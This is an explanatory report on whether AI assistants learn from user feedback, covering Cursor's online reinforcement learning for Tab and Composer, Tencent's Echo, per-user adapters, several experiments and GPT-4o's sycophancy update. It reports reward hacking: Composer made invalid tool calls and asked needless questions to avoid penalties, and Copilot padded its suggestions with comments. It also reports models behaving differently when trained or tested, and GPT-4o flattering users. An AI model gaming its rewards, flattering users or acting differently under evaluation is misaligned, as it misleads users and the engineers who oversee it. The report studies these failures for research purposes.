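Complaints might be more useful, since they often describe what was wrong. To test this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either using the user's complaint or working from the original question alone. They then trained two small models on the rewrites. Training one of them, Mistral-7B, on WildChat rewrites that used the complaints raised its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks, from 5.77 to 6.32. But it cut the score on WildBench, which has longer and more complex tasks, from 51.66 to 31.80. Training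 on rewritten answers from randomly chosen conversations, without any feedback, gave a WildBench score of 56.16. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual tests hide the benefit of user feedback. They had models improve 1,000 answers that real users had criticised, both with and without seeing the criticism. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger model acting as judge preferred that version 34% of the time for Gemini's answers and 54% for Qwen's. Liu and colleagues also used a model as judge,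 so their tests may have missed some improvements.

This reply doesn't settle the question. The model that checked for fixes agreed with human annotators only slightly more often than chance on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with a kappa of 0.81 on artificial errors. The models also had the criticism in their context while they revised, so the experiment shows that feedback helps repair the answer it refers to, but not that training on such feedback improves answers to new questions.

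A correction may also be right for one person but wrong for others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% was classified that way. Their example of feedback that shouldn't apply to everyone is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The London user's preference for day-first dates is similar.

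*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for sorting feedback into three types. Let V(x) be the set of answers that fully satisfy a request x, and V(x; c) the part of that set that also satisfies a comment c. If the two sets are the same, the comment is a "Fix" and should change the model's default behaviour, because every good answer has to satisfy it. If V(x; c) is smaller but not empty, the comment is a "Spec", a preference among good answers. Anything that gives no reliable direction, such as a new and unrelated request, is "Null", and the model doesn't train on it.

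The London user asks when her parcel will arrive, and the assistant could validly write 4 March as either 04/03/2026 or 03/04/2026, so her comment "put the day first" is a Spec. If the assistant had given the wrong day, her correction would be a Fix. Li and colleagues train one small set of extra weights on Fixes and another to decide when a Spec applies to a new question but the answer doesn't already satisfy it. They report strong results on two benchmarks, one of which uses simulated feedback. Telling a Spec from a Fix depends on context that the company may not have, since the same comment could be a Fix if the user's request had mentioned a British reader.

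### Permission, training and improvement

A setting that allows training shows only that the company may train on chats. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. Meta lists interactions with its AI features among the training data it regularly adds, and Google says that it uses reviewers' suggested answers in training. All three companies state directly that training happens, but none says how many chats were used or which models learned from them.

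The evidence for Anthropic is slightly weaker because the company lists chats that users have allowed it to use among its sources of training data, but doesn't say which Claude models learned from them. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries of their training data under a new California law. The summaries list user-provided data, subject to opt-outs, according to PYMNTS, but don't identify specific datasets. Amazon's notice in Nova is evidence that the company has permission to train on chats, but not that it has done so.

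Evidence that training on users' data improved a product is rarer still. GitHub says that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages after it began training on data from Microsoft employees. It doesn't say by how much or how it measured this, and Microsoft's engineers may not be typical of Copilot's users. Meta's experiment has the best design and published figures, but it increased hearts while reducing helpfulness somewhat. OpenAI says that training on conversations improves ChatGPT but gives no measurements. For chat assistants, an estimate can therefore treat training on users' data as established at several large companies, but there is no published figure for how much this improved the models.

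## Assistants retrained within hours on live use

A chat usually takes months to influence the model that everybody uses. Cursor, an AI code editor, has cut this delay to a few hours for two of its models. One, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, and the other, Composer, is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor described Tab's training in September 2025 and Composer's in March 2026, and these are the best-documented cases of online learning in assistants. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, that the product has since become Grok Build.

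### A reward for knowing when to stay silent

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor Tab predicts what she will do next. If it is confident enough, it displays the prediction, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a low acceptance rate means the product often distracts people with wrong suggestions. A more capable model solves only part of this problem, because sometimes nothing in the code indicates what the programmer will do next, and then Tab should suggest nothing.

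One solution is a separate filter that estimates how likely the programmer is to accept a suggestion and blocks the unlikely ones. GitHub Copilot had one in 2022, according to an analysis by Parth Thakkar that Jackson and colleagues cite. It used 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and it blocked suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used reinforcement learning.

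In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so making it is better than staying silent. At a 10% chance, the expected reward is −0.15, and silence is better. A model that maximises this reward will make only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one would set the threshold at any chosen t. Tab's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to other places in the code and suggest more edits there, so its threshold may not be 25%.

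### From a reaction to new weights

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The "policy" is the set of probabilities that the model gives to its possible actions, which here means each possible suggestion and showing nothing. The method lets the model vary its actions, records the reward for each, and changes the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely:

∇J = E[R × ∇ log π(a | s)].

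J is the average reward, s is the state of the code, a is the action, π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action in that state, R is the reward, and E is the average over the model's own actions. ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to increase a quantity fastest. So a positive reward moves the weights towards repeating the action, and a negative reward moves them away from it, in proportion to the size of the reward.

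Suppose that one internal score determines whether Tab shows a particular suggestion, and that Tab currently shows it 60% of the time. With the same conversion from scores to probabilities as in the recommender example, the log probability of showing the suggestion rises at a rate of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 as the score rises. An acceptance therefore pushes the score up by 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, and a rejection pushes it down by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, before the learning rate scales both. Neither update requires an estimate of p. If one programmer in four accepts, three rejections cancel one acceptance and the score doesn't change. If two in five accept, the average push is 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 upwards, and Tab will show the suggestion more often.

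The formula averages over the current model's actions, so the data should come from that same version, which is called on-policy data. After an update, Tab might start making suggestions that the old version almost never made, and the old logs would contain few reactions to them. Engineers can partly correct for this by reweighting old records, but they can't recover reactions to suggestions that nobody saw. So Cursor has to release each new checkpoint and see how programmers respond before the next training step.

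In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million per cycle. This is an upper limit on the training data from one cycle, since Cursor doesn't say what share of users received the intermediate checkpoints or how many requests it trained on.

The resulting model became Cursor's default. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The table applies these changes to a hypothetical starting point of 1,000 suggestions and a 30% acceptance rate.

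| | Previous model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 38.4% |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Not accepted | 700 | 487 |

The number of accepted suggestions barely changes, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. But programmers get about 30% fewer unwanted interruptions, or 27% fewer if the starting acceptance rate was 20%. The reward was designed to reduce these interruptions. Cursor doesn't say whether it compared the two models in a randomised test, or whether they differed in anything besides the online training.

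### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is harder to train than Tab, because a single request can lead it to read files, run commands and edit code in several places. Companies mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) says that these environments can reproduce a computer quite well, but that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

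Cursor trains its model on real use. The editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor converts these responses into rewards, using billions of tokens (pieces of words) from the interactions. It then adjusts all the model's weights and runs automated tests on the new version, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new checkpoint.

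The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release up to four or five versions a day to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. At the time, users typically gave feedback within an hour of an edit, so nearly all the data could come from the version being trained. The feedback is noisy, and each update needs a lot of data to improve the model.

Cursor reports that in A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users spend waiting, fell by 10.3%. The announcement doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points, how many people took part, or how many updates separated the versions. If the changes are relative, and 10% of requests had previously led to a dissatisfied message, that share would have fallen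 to about 9.7%, a much smaller improvement than Tab's.

The first two measures also resemble the signals Composer trains on, so improvements in them may partly reflect the model getting better at earning its reward. Such gains can be misleading, as in Meta's experiment, where hearts increased while helpfulness fell. A kept edit is probably a better sign of quality than a heart, because a programmer has to deal with the problems bad code causes, but it doesn't prove the code was good.

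### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer twice learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the instructions an agent gives to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

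Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant Composer never had an incentive to stop asking them. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Without the change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

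Both problems resemble Tab's reward rule, in which doing nothing is better than an action with a negative expected reward. This rule suits Tab because programmers don't ask for its suggestions, and a wrong one distracts them. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a difficult bug wants it to try, even if the attempt may fail.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users notice when the model isn't helping. They say each attempt therefore works like a bug report. That is true only if users' reactions get into the training data. With the broken tool calls, Cursor was discarding the examples that would have penalised the behaviour, so more complaints about those tasks wouldn't have corrected the model.

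### Learning from the finished code

Whether a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion shows if it was good enough, but not what a better one would have been. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) get that information from the code programmers end up writing. They tested the method in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent.

Suppose CodeBuddy suggests the line "total = sum(prices)", and the programmer instead writes "total = sum(prices) * (1 + vat)", followed by four lines that print a receipt. The system uses the code before and after the original cursor position as two anchors. It waits until she moves to another file or changes one of the anchors, then saves everything she has written between them.

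The saved text has five lines, more than the assistant should have suggested at once. A second language model therefore cuts it to the line she needed at that moment, the one with the tax, without changing its logic. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information. CodeBuddy's model then trains to produce the corrected line from the code that originally surrounded the cursor. This is ordinary supervised training, in which the model imitates a correct answer and needs no reward.

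The model also learns from the data when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, the best mixture had one example with no suggestion for every ten with code. A higher share of examples with no suggestion made the model withhold help too often.

Over five months, the acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, a relative increase of 39%, while the share of code that came from the assistant rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, a relative increase of only 9%. If programmers wrote about the same amount of code, the assistant must have offered roughly a fifth less code, through fewer or shorter suggestions. As with Tab, much of the gain in acceptance came from being more selective. Acceptance among users outside the company rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's programmers.

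Dong and colleagues mainly used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, and attribute the monthly gains to better ways of extracting, trimming, checking and mixing the data. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who made about 2.7 million requests a day, so the training set was equivalent to less than 2% of one day's requests. Although the paper refers to continuous and perpetual learning, Echo is best counted as repeated retraining by engineers, not a live loop. The paper doesn't describe a randomised comparison behind the main result, so other changes over the five months may have contributed.

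More data would probably help. In an offline test on Python code, increasing the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples generally made the model's suggestions match a reference more closely. But a programmer's final code isn't always right. It may contain a temporary workaround, which the model would learn to suggest to others.

### Later models and other companies

It is unclear whether Cursor still uses these fast cycles for its more recent models. *Cursor Composer 2*, a page by Fireworks AI, which provided infrastructure for the training, lists "production feedback loops" among the methods behind that version but doesn't say how often the weights were updated. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor emphasised artificial tasks, using 25 times as many as for Composer 2.

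In July, Cursor released a model it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, compared with billions in one Composer cycle, and covered how developers work and interact with agents. Training on this data also counts as learning after release, but through ordinary retraining. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026).

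Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger model with a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Such tasks fit poorly into a five-hour cycle, because the user may not judge the result until the next day. In March, Jackson and colleagues predicted that longer tasks would make feedback rarer but clearer, as people would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. They said they were adapting the training to this, and were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

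Neither Grok announcement mentions releases every few hours. In July, Cursor said it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release new models of that size, but by November its website's main menu listed Grok and no longer listed Composer. A menu is weak evidence, and Cursor may still be retraining Tab or Composer several times a day. Retraining at that pace is documented for both products in the past but unconfirmed for late 2026.

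GitHub Copilot, a direct competitor, uses a slower process. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a 2025 model trained on public and internal code, then on synthetic examples, and finally with reinforcement learning. GitHub released the model only after A/B tests showed significant improvements. GitHub found that optimising heavily for acceptance can favour many short, easy suggestions, so it also measures how much accepted code programmers keep. Early training also led to reward hacking, in which the model wrote too many comments because the reward favoured longer suggestions.

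The newest Copilot model shows that on-policy data don't always require a release. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model in training wrote eight answers to each of many stored editing situations, and a language model judged whether each was good enough. The answers always came from the current version, but no programmer had to see them. Cursor needs frequent releases because it wants real people to judge the answers.

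Copilot's users still influenced the result. Microsoft compared the judge's verdicts with programmers' decisions to accept or dismiss suggestions, and an AI agent revised the judge's instructions over 24 rounds to make the verdicts match those decisions more closely. The team ran reinforcement learning 208 times, tested 24 candidates in A/B experiments and released two. Most experiments lasted at least a week, and the shortest took five days, about as long as 24 Composer cycles.

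Those experiments also show how hard it is to detect the gain from a single update. In the final one, accepted suggestions rose by 4.43%, with a margin of error of 7.41 points either way, so a gain as small as Composer's 2.28% would have been undetectable. A company could also easily credit retraining for an improvement in user behaviour that had another cause. When Microsoft stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again in a different form, dismissals fell by 22.40% with no change to the model.

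Other developers collect feedback from live use without retraining as quickly. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes giving an unfinished coding model to a small group of users so that their reactions could guide further training. In November 2026, Microsoft added tools to Foundry, its platform for companies that build AI agents. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*, reports that experts can rate and comment on records of an agent's work, and that customers can apply reinforcement learning to supported models using their own data. Each improved version becomes the baseline for the next. These tools make it easier for a company to build a product that learns from use, but the company decides how often to update it, and the launch alone doesn't show how many companies have built one.

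All the fast cycles described here are in coding tools. When Cursor published its work on Tab, Jackson and colleagues called their approach unusual. They said most other language model providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model only every few months. Grok 4.5 and 4.7 are for general office work as well as programming, but Cursor's descriptions of them fit that slower pattern.

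### Is this learning during use?

Tab and Composer don't learn while they answer. Cursor calculates updates separately, so a programmer who rejects a suggestion at 10:00 is still using the same weights at 10:01. By the strict standard in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's post, neither model learns during use. Yandex's music recommender wouldn't meet that standard either, because its weights stay fixed between deliveries every ten minutes, though few people would deny that it learns from live use.

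Tab and Composer are better described as online learning, because Cursor repeatedly updated their weights from live behaviour with little delay. In an eight-hour working day, a programmer might have used four or five versions of Tab, or one or two new versions of Composer, without a named release. Each version depended partly on how people had responded to the one before. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) uses a broader definition, which covers any coding agent that improves by keeping and reusing updates from its experience. This definition sets no limit on the delay, so it could also include much slower retraining.

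Cursor tests each checkpoint, so it has a chance to reject a bad version, but it describes these tests only for Composer and doesn't say whether a person approves each release. Five hours is also too short for the week-long experiments that Microsoft runs.

Comparing each version only with the previous one could also miss a gradual change. Suppose the tests reject any version that is 2% less likely to edit code than the last, and each new version is 0.5% less likely. Every version passes, but after ten days and 48 releases, the model is 21% less likely to edit code than at the start. To catch this, a company has to also compare new versions with a fixed older one, or track the behaviour in live use, as Cursor did when Composer started asking too many questions.

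## Why the largest assistants are not known to update their weights during use

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI appear not to have published any statement that their general assistants update their weights from live use. In January, Barez wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that continual learning at scale hadn't arrived for the most advanced models. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems don't change their weights while they answer.

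Elon Musk came closest to claiming that a large assistant updates its weights during use. On 17 February 2026, he announced a public beta of Grok 4.20 and said it was capable of "rapid learning" and would improve every week. The best available account is *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a blog post by BASENOR, a shop that sells Tesla accessories. It suggests that xAI used continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning, but it infers this from the weekly schedule. Musk also promised release notes with each update, which fits frequent retraining better than a model that changes during use. According to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), the second beta came out on 3 March, two weeks after the first.

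### Why live updates are difficult

Training a model on one kind of question can damage its answers to another, because both use the same weights. In a toy version of the date example, a model scores each date question as s = w · x, where a higher score makes the model more likely to put the day first. The first entry of x is 1 for any date question, and the second is 1 if the user is British, so x is (1, 1) for the London user and (1, 0) for the Chicago user. With starting weights of (−1, 0), both users have a score of −1, which converts to a 27% chance of putting the day first under the conversion used for recommenders.

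The company now trains on the London user's correction until her score is +1. The smallest change that achieves this adds (1, 1) to the weights, making them (0, 1). Her chance of day first rises to 73%, but the Chicago user's rises too, to 50%. In general,

change for Chicago = change for London × (x_London · x_Chicago) / ‖x_London‖²,

which here is 2 × 1/2 = 1. A question that shared no features with hers would be unaffected. In a large language model, though, most questions share features with a great many others.

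Researchers call a severe loss of earlier skills "catastrophic forgetting". The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In the toy model, training on both users leads to weights of (−1, 2), which give each of them the right format. A real company has to choose which of thousands of old skills to include, and training on them takes time. Refusing dangerous requests depends on the same weights, so that skill is also at risk.

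Cursor updated all of Composer's weights in about five hours, so *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, goes too far in claiming that developers must retrain a model on everything it has learned whenever they update it. However, Composer had a narrower job than a general assistant.

Live training also needs a quick way to judge each answer, which open conversation often doesn't provide. Training on the user's immediate reaction may reinforce advice that merely sounded good, but waiting to see how the advice turned out loses the speed that live updating is meant to provide.

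Privacy is another obstacle. Training on a message makes its wording more likely in later answers, so a secret one person types could in principle appear in an answer to someone else. A rare name or an unusual phrase repeated across many chats is a particular risk. Staff have time to filter the data and check what the model has memorised when releases are a few months apart, but with hourly updates, automatic filters would have to catch nearly everything the first time.

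People could also manipulate the model. On Meta AI, about one message in a thousand received a heart, so ten million messages would produce about 10,000 hearts. Five hundred fake accounts could match that by giving 20 hearts each, and far fewer hearts would be enough to dominate the feedback on one obscure subject. Slower releases don't remove this risk, but they give the company more time to notice the fake accounts.

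Frequent updates would also make models harder to test. At one release every five hours, a company would put out about 34 versions during a week-long evaluation. It could run automatic tests on each, but it couldn't have experts spend days checking whether each version would help someone make biological weapons. Barez also warns that if the model learns while being tested, it may learn to pass the tests. Testing a frozen copy avoids that problem, but the live model will have changed by the time the results arrive.

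### The cost of separate weights for each user

Giving each user separate weights would solve some of these problems. A London user's correction wouldn't change the answers given to a user in Chicago, private information would stay in that user's copy, and an attacker would mostly damage his own copy. Keeping a full copy of a large model for each person is impractical, but a company could use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the shared model frozen and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

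For a matrix W with 8,192 rows and columns, LoRA adds BA to W, where B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Together, B and A contain 2 × 8 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, compared with 67 million in W. If the company adapts four such matrices in each of 80 layers, each person's adapter has about 42 million numbers and takes up about 84 megabytes at two bytes per number.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to a company filing reported in Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX*. Storing an adapter for each of them would take about 75 petabytes, or roughly 3,800 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford.

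To produce the next token for a group of users, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. When all the users share the same weights, the chip can read them once for the whole batch, which is a large part of why assistants are cheap to run. For illustration, the table assumes a shared model with 70 billion weights, or 140 gigabytes, and a batch of 100 users.

| | One shared model | Shared model plus adapters | A full copy for each user |
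| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage for 900 million users | 140 gigabytes | 75 petabytes | 126,000 petabytes |
| Weights read per step for 100 users | 140 gigabytes | 148 gigabytes | 14,000 gigabytes |

Adapters add only 6% to the data the chip has to read, whereas full copies multiply it by 100. The total overhead of adapters would be higher than 6%, because the chip also has to load each person's adapter when they connect, keep it in scarce fast memory and do many small calculations instead of one large one. Even so, the demands of serving don't rule out adapters by themselves.

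Training a separate adapter for each user could be an obstacle. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports that each night's adapter training took a median of two minutes on one chip, for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. At that rate, training adapters for 900 million people would take 30 million chip-hours a night, or 1.25 million chips running around the clock, and a model a hundred times larger would need far more. The company could train adapters only for its heaviest users, or train them once a month, but it would still have hundreds of millions of slightly different models and no practical way to test each one.

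The economics are much better for a business that uses one adapter for all its staff. Google's Vertex AI platform already lets customers adapt Gemini with LoRA, according to Transformer, though customers must start that training themselves. The founders of Engram, a start-up, want to go further and train each new task or job context into the weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin argues that models are now limited less by raw intelligence than by how well they understand new and changing contexts.

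### Experiments on learning from use

One way around the shortage of clear feedback is to have the model write notes and then train the notes into its weights. Dong, Ye and colleagues tried this at Microsoft Research with small models playing two puzzle games (*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, 2026). The researchers didn't give the models the rules, and the games returned only text, such as a message that a move had hit a wall. After a set of games, the model wrote general lessons from its own play.

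The researchers then trained the model to behave without the notes as a frozen copy of it behaved with them. For each game situation x and set of notes e, the training reduces

KL( π_new( · | x) ‖ π_old( · | e, x) ),

where π is the model's distribution over possible next tokens and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero when they match. The updated model then plays more games and writes new notes, and the cycle repeats.

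| Share of games solved | Sokoban (4 billion weights) | Frozen Lake (1.7 billion weights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No experience | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Notes in the context | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Notes trained into the weights | 21.4% | 31.1% |

Training on raw records of Sokoban games instead of notes achieved almost nothing (7.8%). The team checked for forgetting by giving the Frozen Lake model a separate test of following instructions, and its score stayed close to the original. The score fell clearly when the model trained on answers written by the copy with the notes instead of its own answers.

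These results are encouraging, but the problems were very easy. The Frozen Lake grid had only nine squares, and the trained model still failed on more than two thirds of the maps. Every game had the same rules, so a lesson learned from one player applied to all of them, and it was always clear whether the player had won. One instruction test also can't show that a general assistant would keep all its other skills.

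*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), examines how to learn more from each piece of feedback. A model with nine billion weights wrote pairs of answers, and a simulated user chose one from each pair. After every 64 choices, the team updated both the model and a second model that predicted the choices. Models trained with earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. If p is the predicted chance that an answer beats its rival, the usual training signal is p − ½, so the signals for the two answers add up to zero. Adding a small constant to each signal prevented the collapse, perhaps because every pair then slightly reinforces the kinds of answers the model already gives.

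The system also selected informative pairs by having 100 small networks predict each choice and presenting the pair on which their predictions differed most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative, but one between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." is not. With both techniques, fewer than 20,000 choices matched the result of 200,000 choices collected in advance from a fixed model. The team's forecast of a 1,000-fold reduction in the choices needed, at a million choices, is an extrapolation.

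A product with hundreds of millions of users could easily collect twenty thousand choices, so a lack of data may not be what stops the big companies from updating their models during use. But the simulated user, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, also scored the final answers, so learning to exploit its quirks would have raised the trained model's score. The simulation also didn't include users who lie, lose interest or organise many fake accounts.

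Kongsilp tested what happens over a longer period. A small model did 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night its adapter trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Regular exams used 50 tasks that the model never trained on. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations on two benchmarks, for up to a year each. The table gives average shop scores out of 100, which started at about 13.

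| Who accepted the lessons | Day 14 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true outcome | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself, after seeing the user's reaction | 19 | 5 after a year, in separate runs |
| A separate model that read the user's reaction | 45 | 15 on day 60 |
| Nobody, so no training | 14 | Not tested |

The model that judged itself improved for several days before it declined. Runs with an earlier version of the separate judge failed faster because that version counted polite thanks as success. It gave the top score to a conversation in which a simulated shopper thanked the assistant "so much for trying" and left with nothing. Three of the five runs with that version collapsed after training on one to three such failures on the first night.

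The version in the table first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were real successes. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having fewer lessons caused the drop.

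Customer service was harder still, because the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. They often thanked it when it hadn't, so 80% of the lessons accepted for training came from failed attempts, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%. Most of those successes were on airline tasks, and the airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while the score on telephone support, which the model never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The experiment had three runs per condition and no untrained group, so this is only suggestive evidence of forgetting.

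The shopping model learned almost nothing except to complete a purchase before it ran out of steps, which a large assistant can already do. A larger model may also be a better judge of its own work. The most useful result for an estimate is probably the year-long run judged by the true outcome, which stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. This shows that nightly weight updates can remain stable on a narrow task with a reliable judge. Programming is closer to those conditions than open conversation, which may help explain why Cursor was the first to update its model's weights from use.

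Google has also tried changing the model's design. Its Titans system runs a small memory network beside a frozen main model and updates that network's weights when it receives unexpected input. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, uses some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". The model Google built with it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google's tests didn't cover learning new skills in real use.

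### Do assistants need it?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks language models' inability to learn on the job is a major obstacle, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has agreed. Patel gives the example of a video editor, who spends months learning what he and his audience like. He says a language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't help it improve as he would an employee. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is too complex for any fixed model, so systems must keep updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed founded Oak Lab to build such systems, so they have a stake in this view.

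Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that broad training plus long contexts might be enough. Patel argued that programming is unusual because the code records so much of what a worker has to learn. Amodei answered that context is enough in this case, because a model can read a company's code into its context, while a new programmer may need six months to understand it. Patel also said that people find models get worse with very long contexts, which Amodei regards as an engineering problem.

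Some models can already accept close to the amount of text that months of work would produce. If an editor's instructions, drafts and comments came to 20,000 tokens a working day, six months would produce about 2.5 million tokens, and in January several models could already take one to two million. *Prosaic Continual Learning* adds that summaries and documentation can shorten the record. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that models would transform the world even without such learning.

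The disagreement is largely about how much of a job can be written down. Microsoft's puzzle experiment offers a little evidence, because it tested the same lessons both as notes in the context and as training for the weights. The notes produced 77% of the total gain in Sokoban and 69% in Frozen Lake, and the training added the rest. But a puzzle's rules are much easier to put into words than a video editor's sense of timing. Assistants also became much more capable during 2026 through ordinary releases, which supports Mowshowitz's claim but doesn't show that an assistant can learn Patel's taste.

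Several people have put dates on their forecasts. Transformer's article includes Patel's forecast from 2025 and one by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. AIchemist Vaults' published notes, *Continual Learning Models by Q2 2026*, include one by the commentator Nate B. Jones.

| Forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jones: the first systems that learn after release, perhaps "janky" | End of June 2026 | Wrong for the big assistants; right if coding tools count |
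| Douglas: continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | No public sign of it, with under a month left |
| Amodei, February 2026: a "good chance" of solving it | February 2027 to February 2028 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, February 2026: AI as good as an editor with six months on the job, at about even odds | Within one to three years | Not yet due |
| Patel, June 2025: no solution within the next few years | No exact date | Correct so far |

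Jones's forecast that at least one product would retrain on live use by mid-2026 was an easy one, because Cursor was already doing this with Tab in September 2025. Douglas's forecast is hard to score, because he and Patel could look at the same product and disagree about whether it was "satisfying". It would be easier to score a forecast that a company will announce, by a given date, a general assistant that updates its weights from live use at least once a day.

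## What goes wrong when products learn from users

People sometimes like answers that are wrong or bad for them, so a product that learns from users' reactions can become more pleasing while its answers get worse. Composer's broken tool calls were a minor case of such reward hacking. The best-documented case in a general assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

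### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025, and gave the details on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them into a single model. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers based on signals such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like them. This time the changes included fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

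Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but such changes can still fail in combination. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of two new changes favours the flattering answer by 0.12. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores 0.08 higher, so testing each change separately reveals no problem. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, and training starts to favour it.

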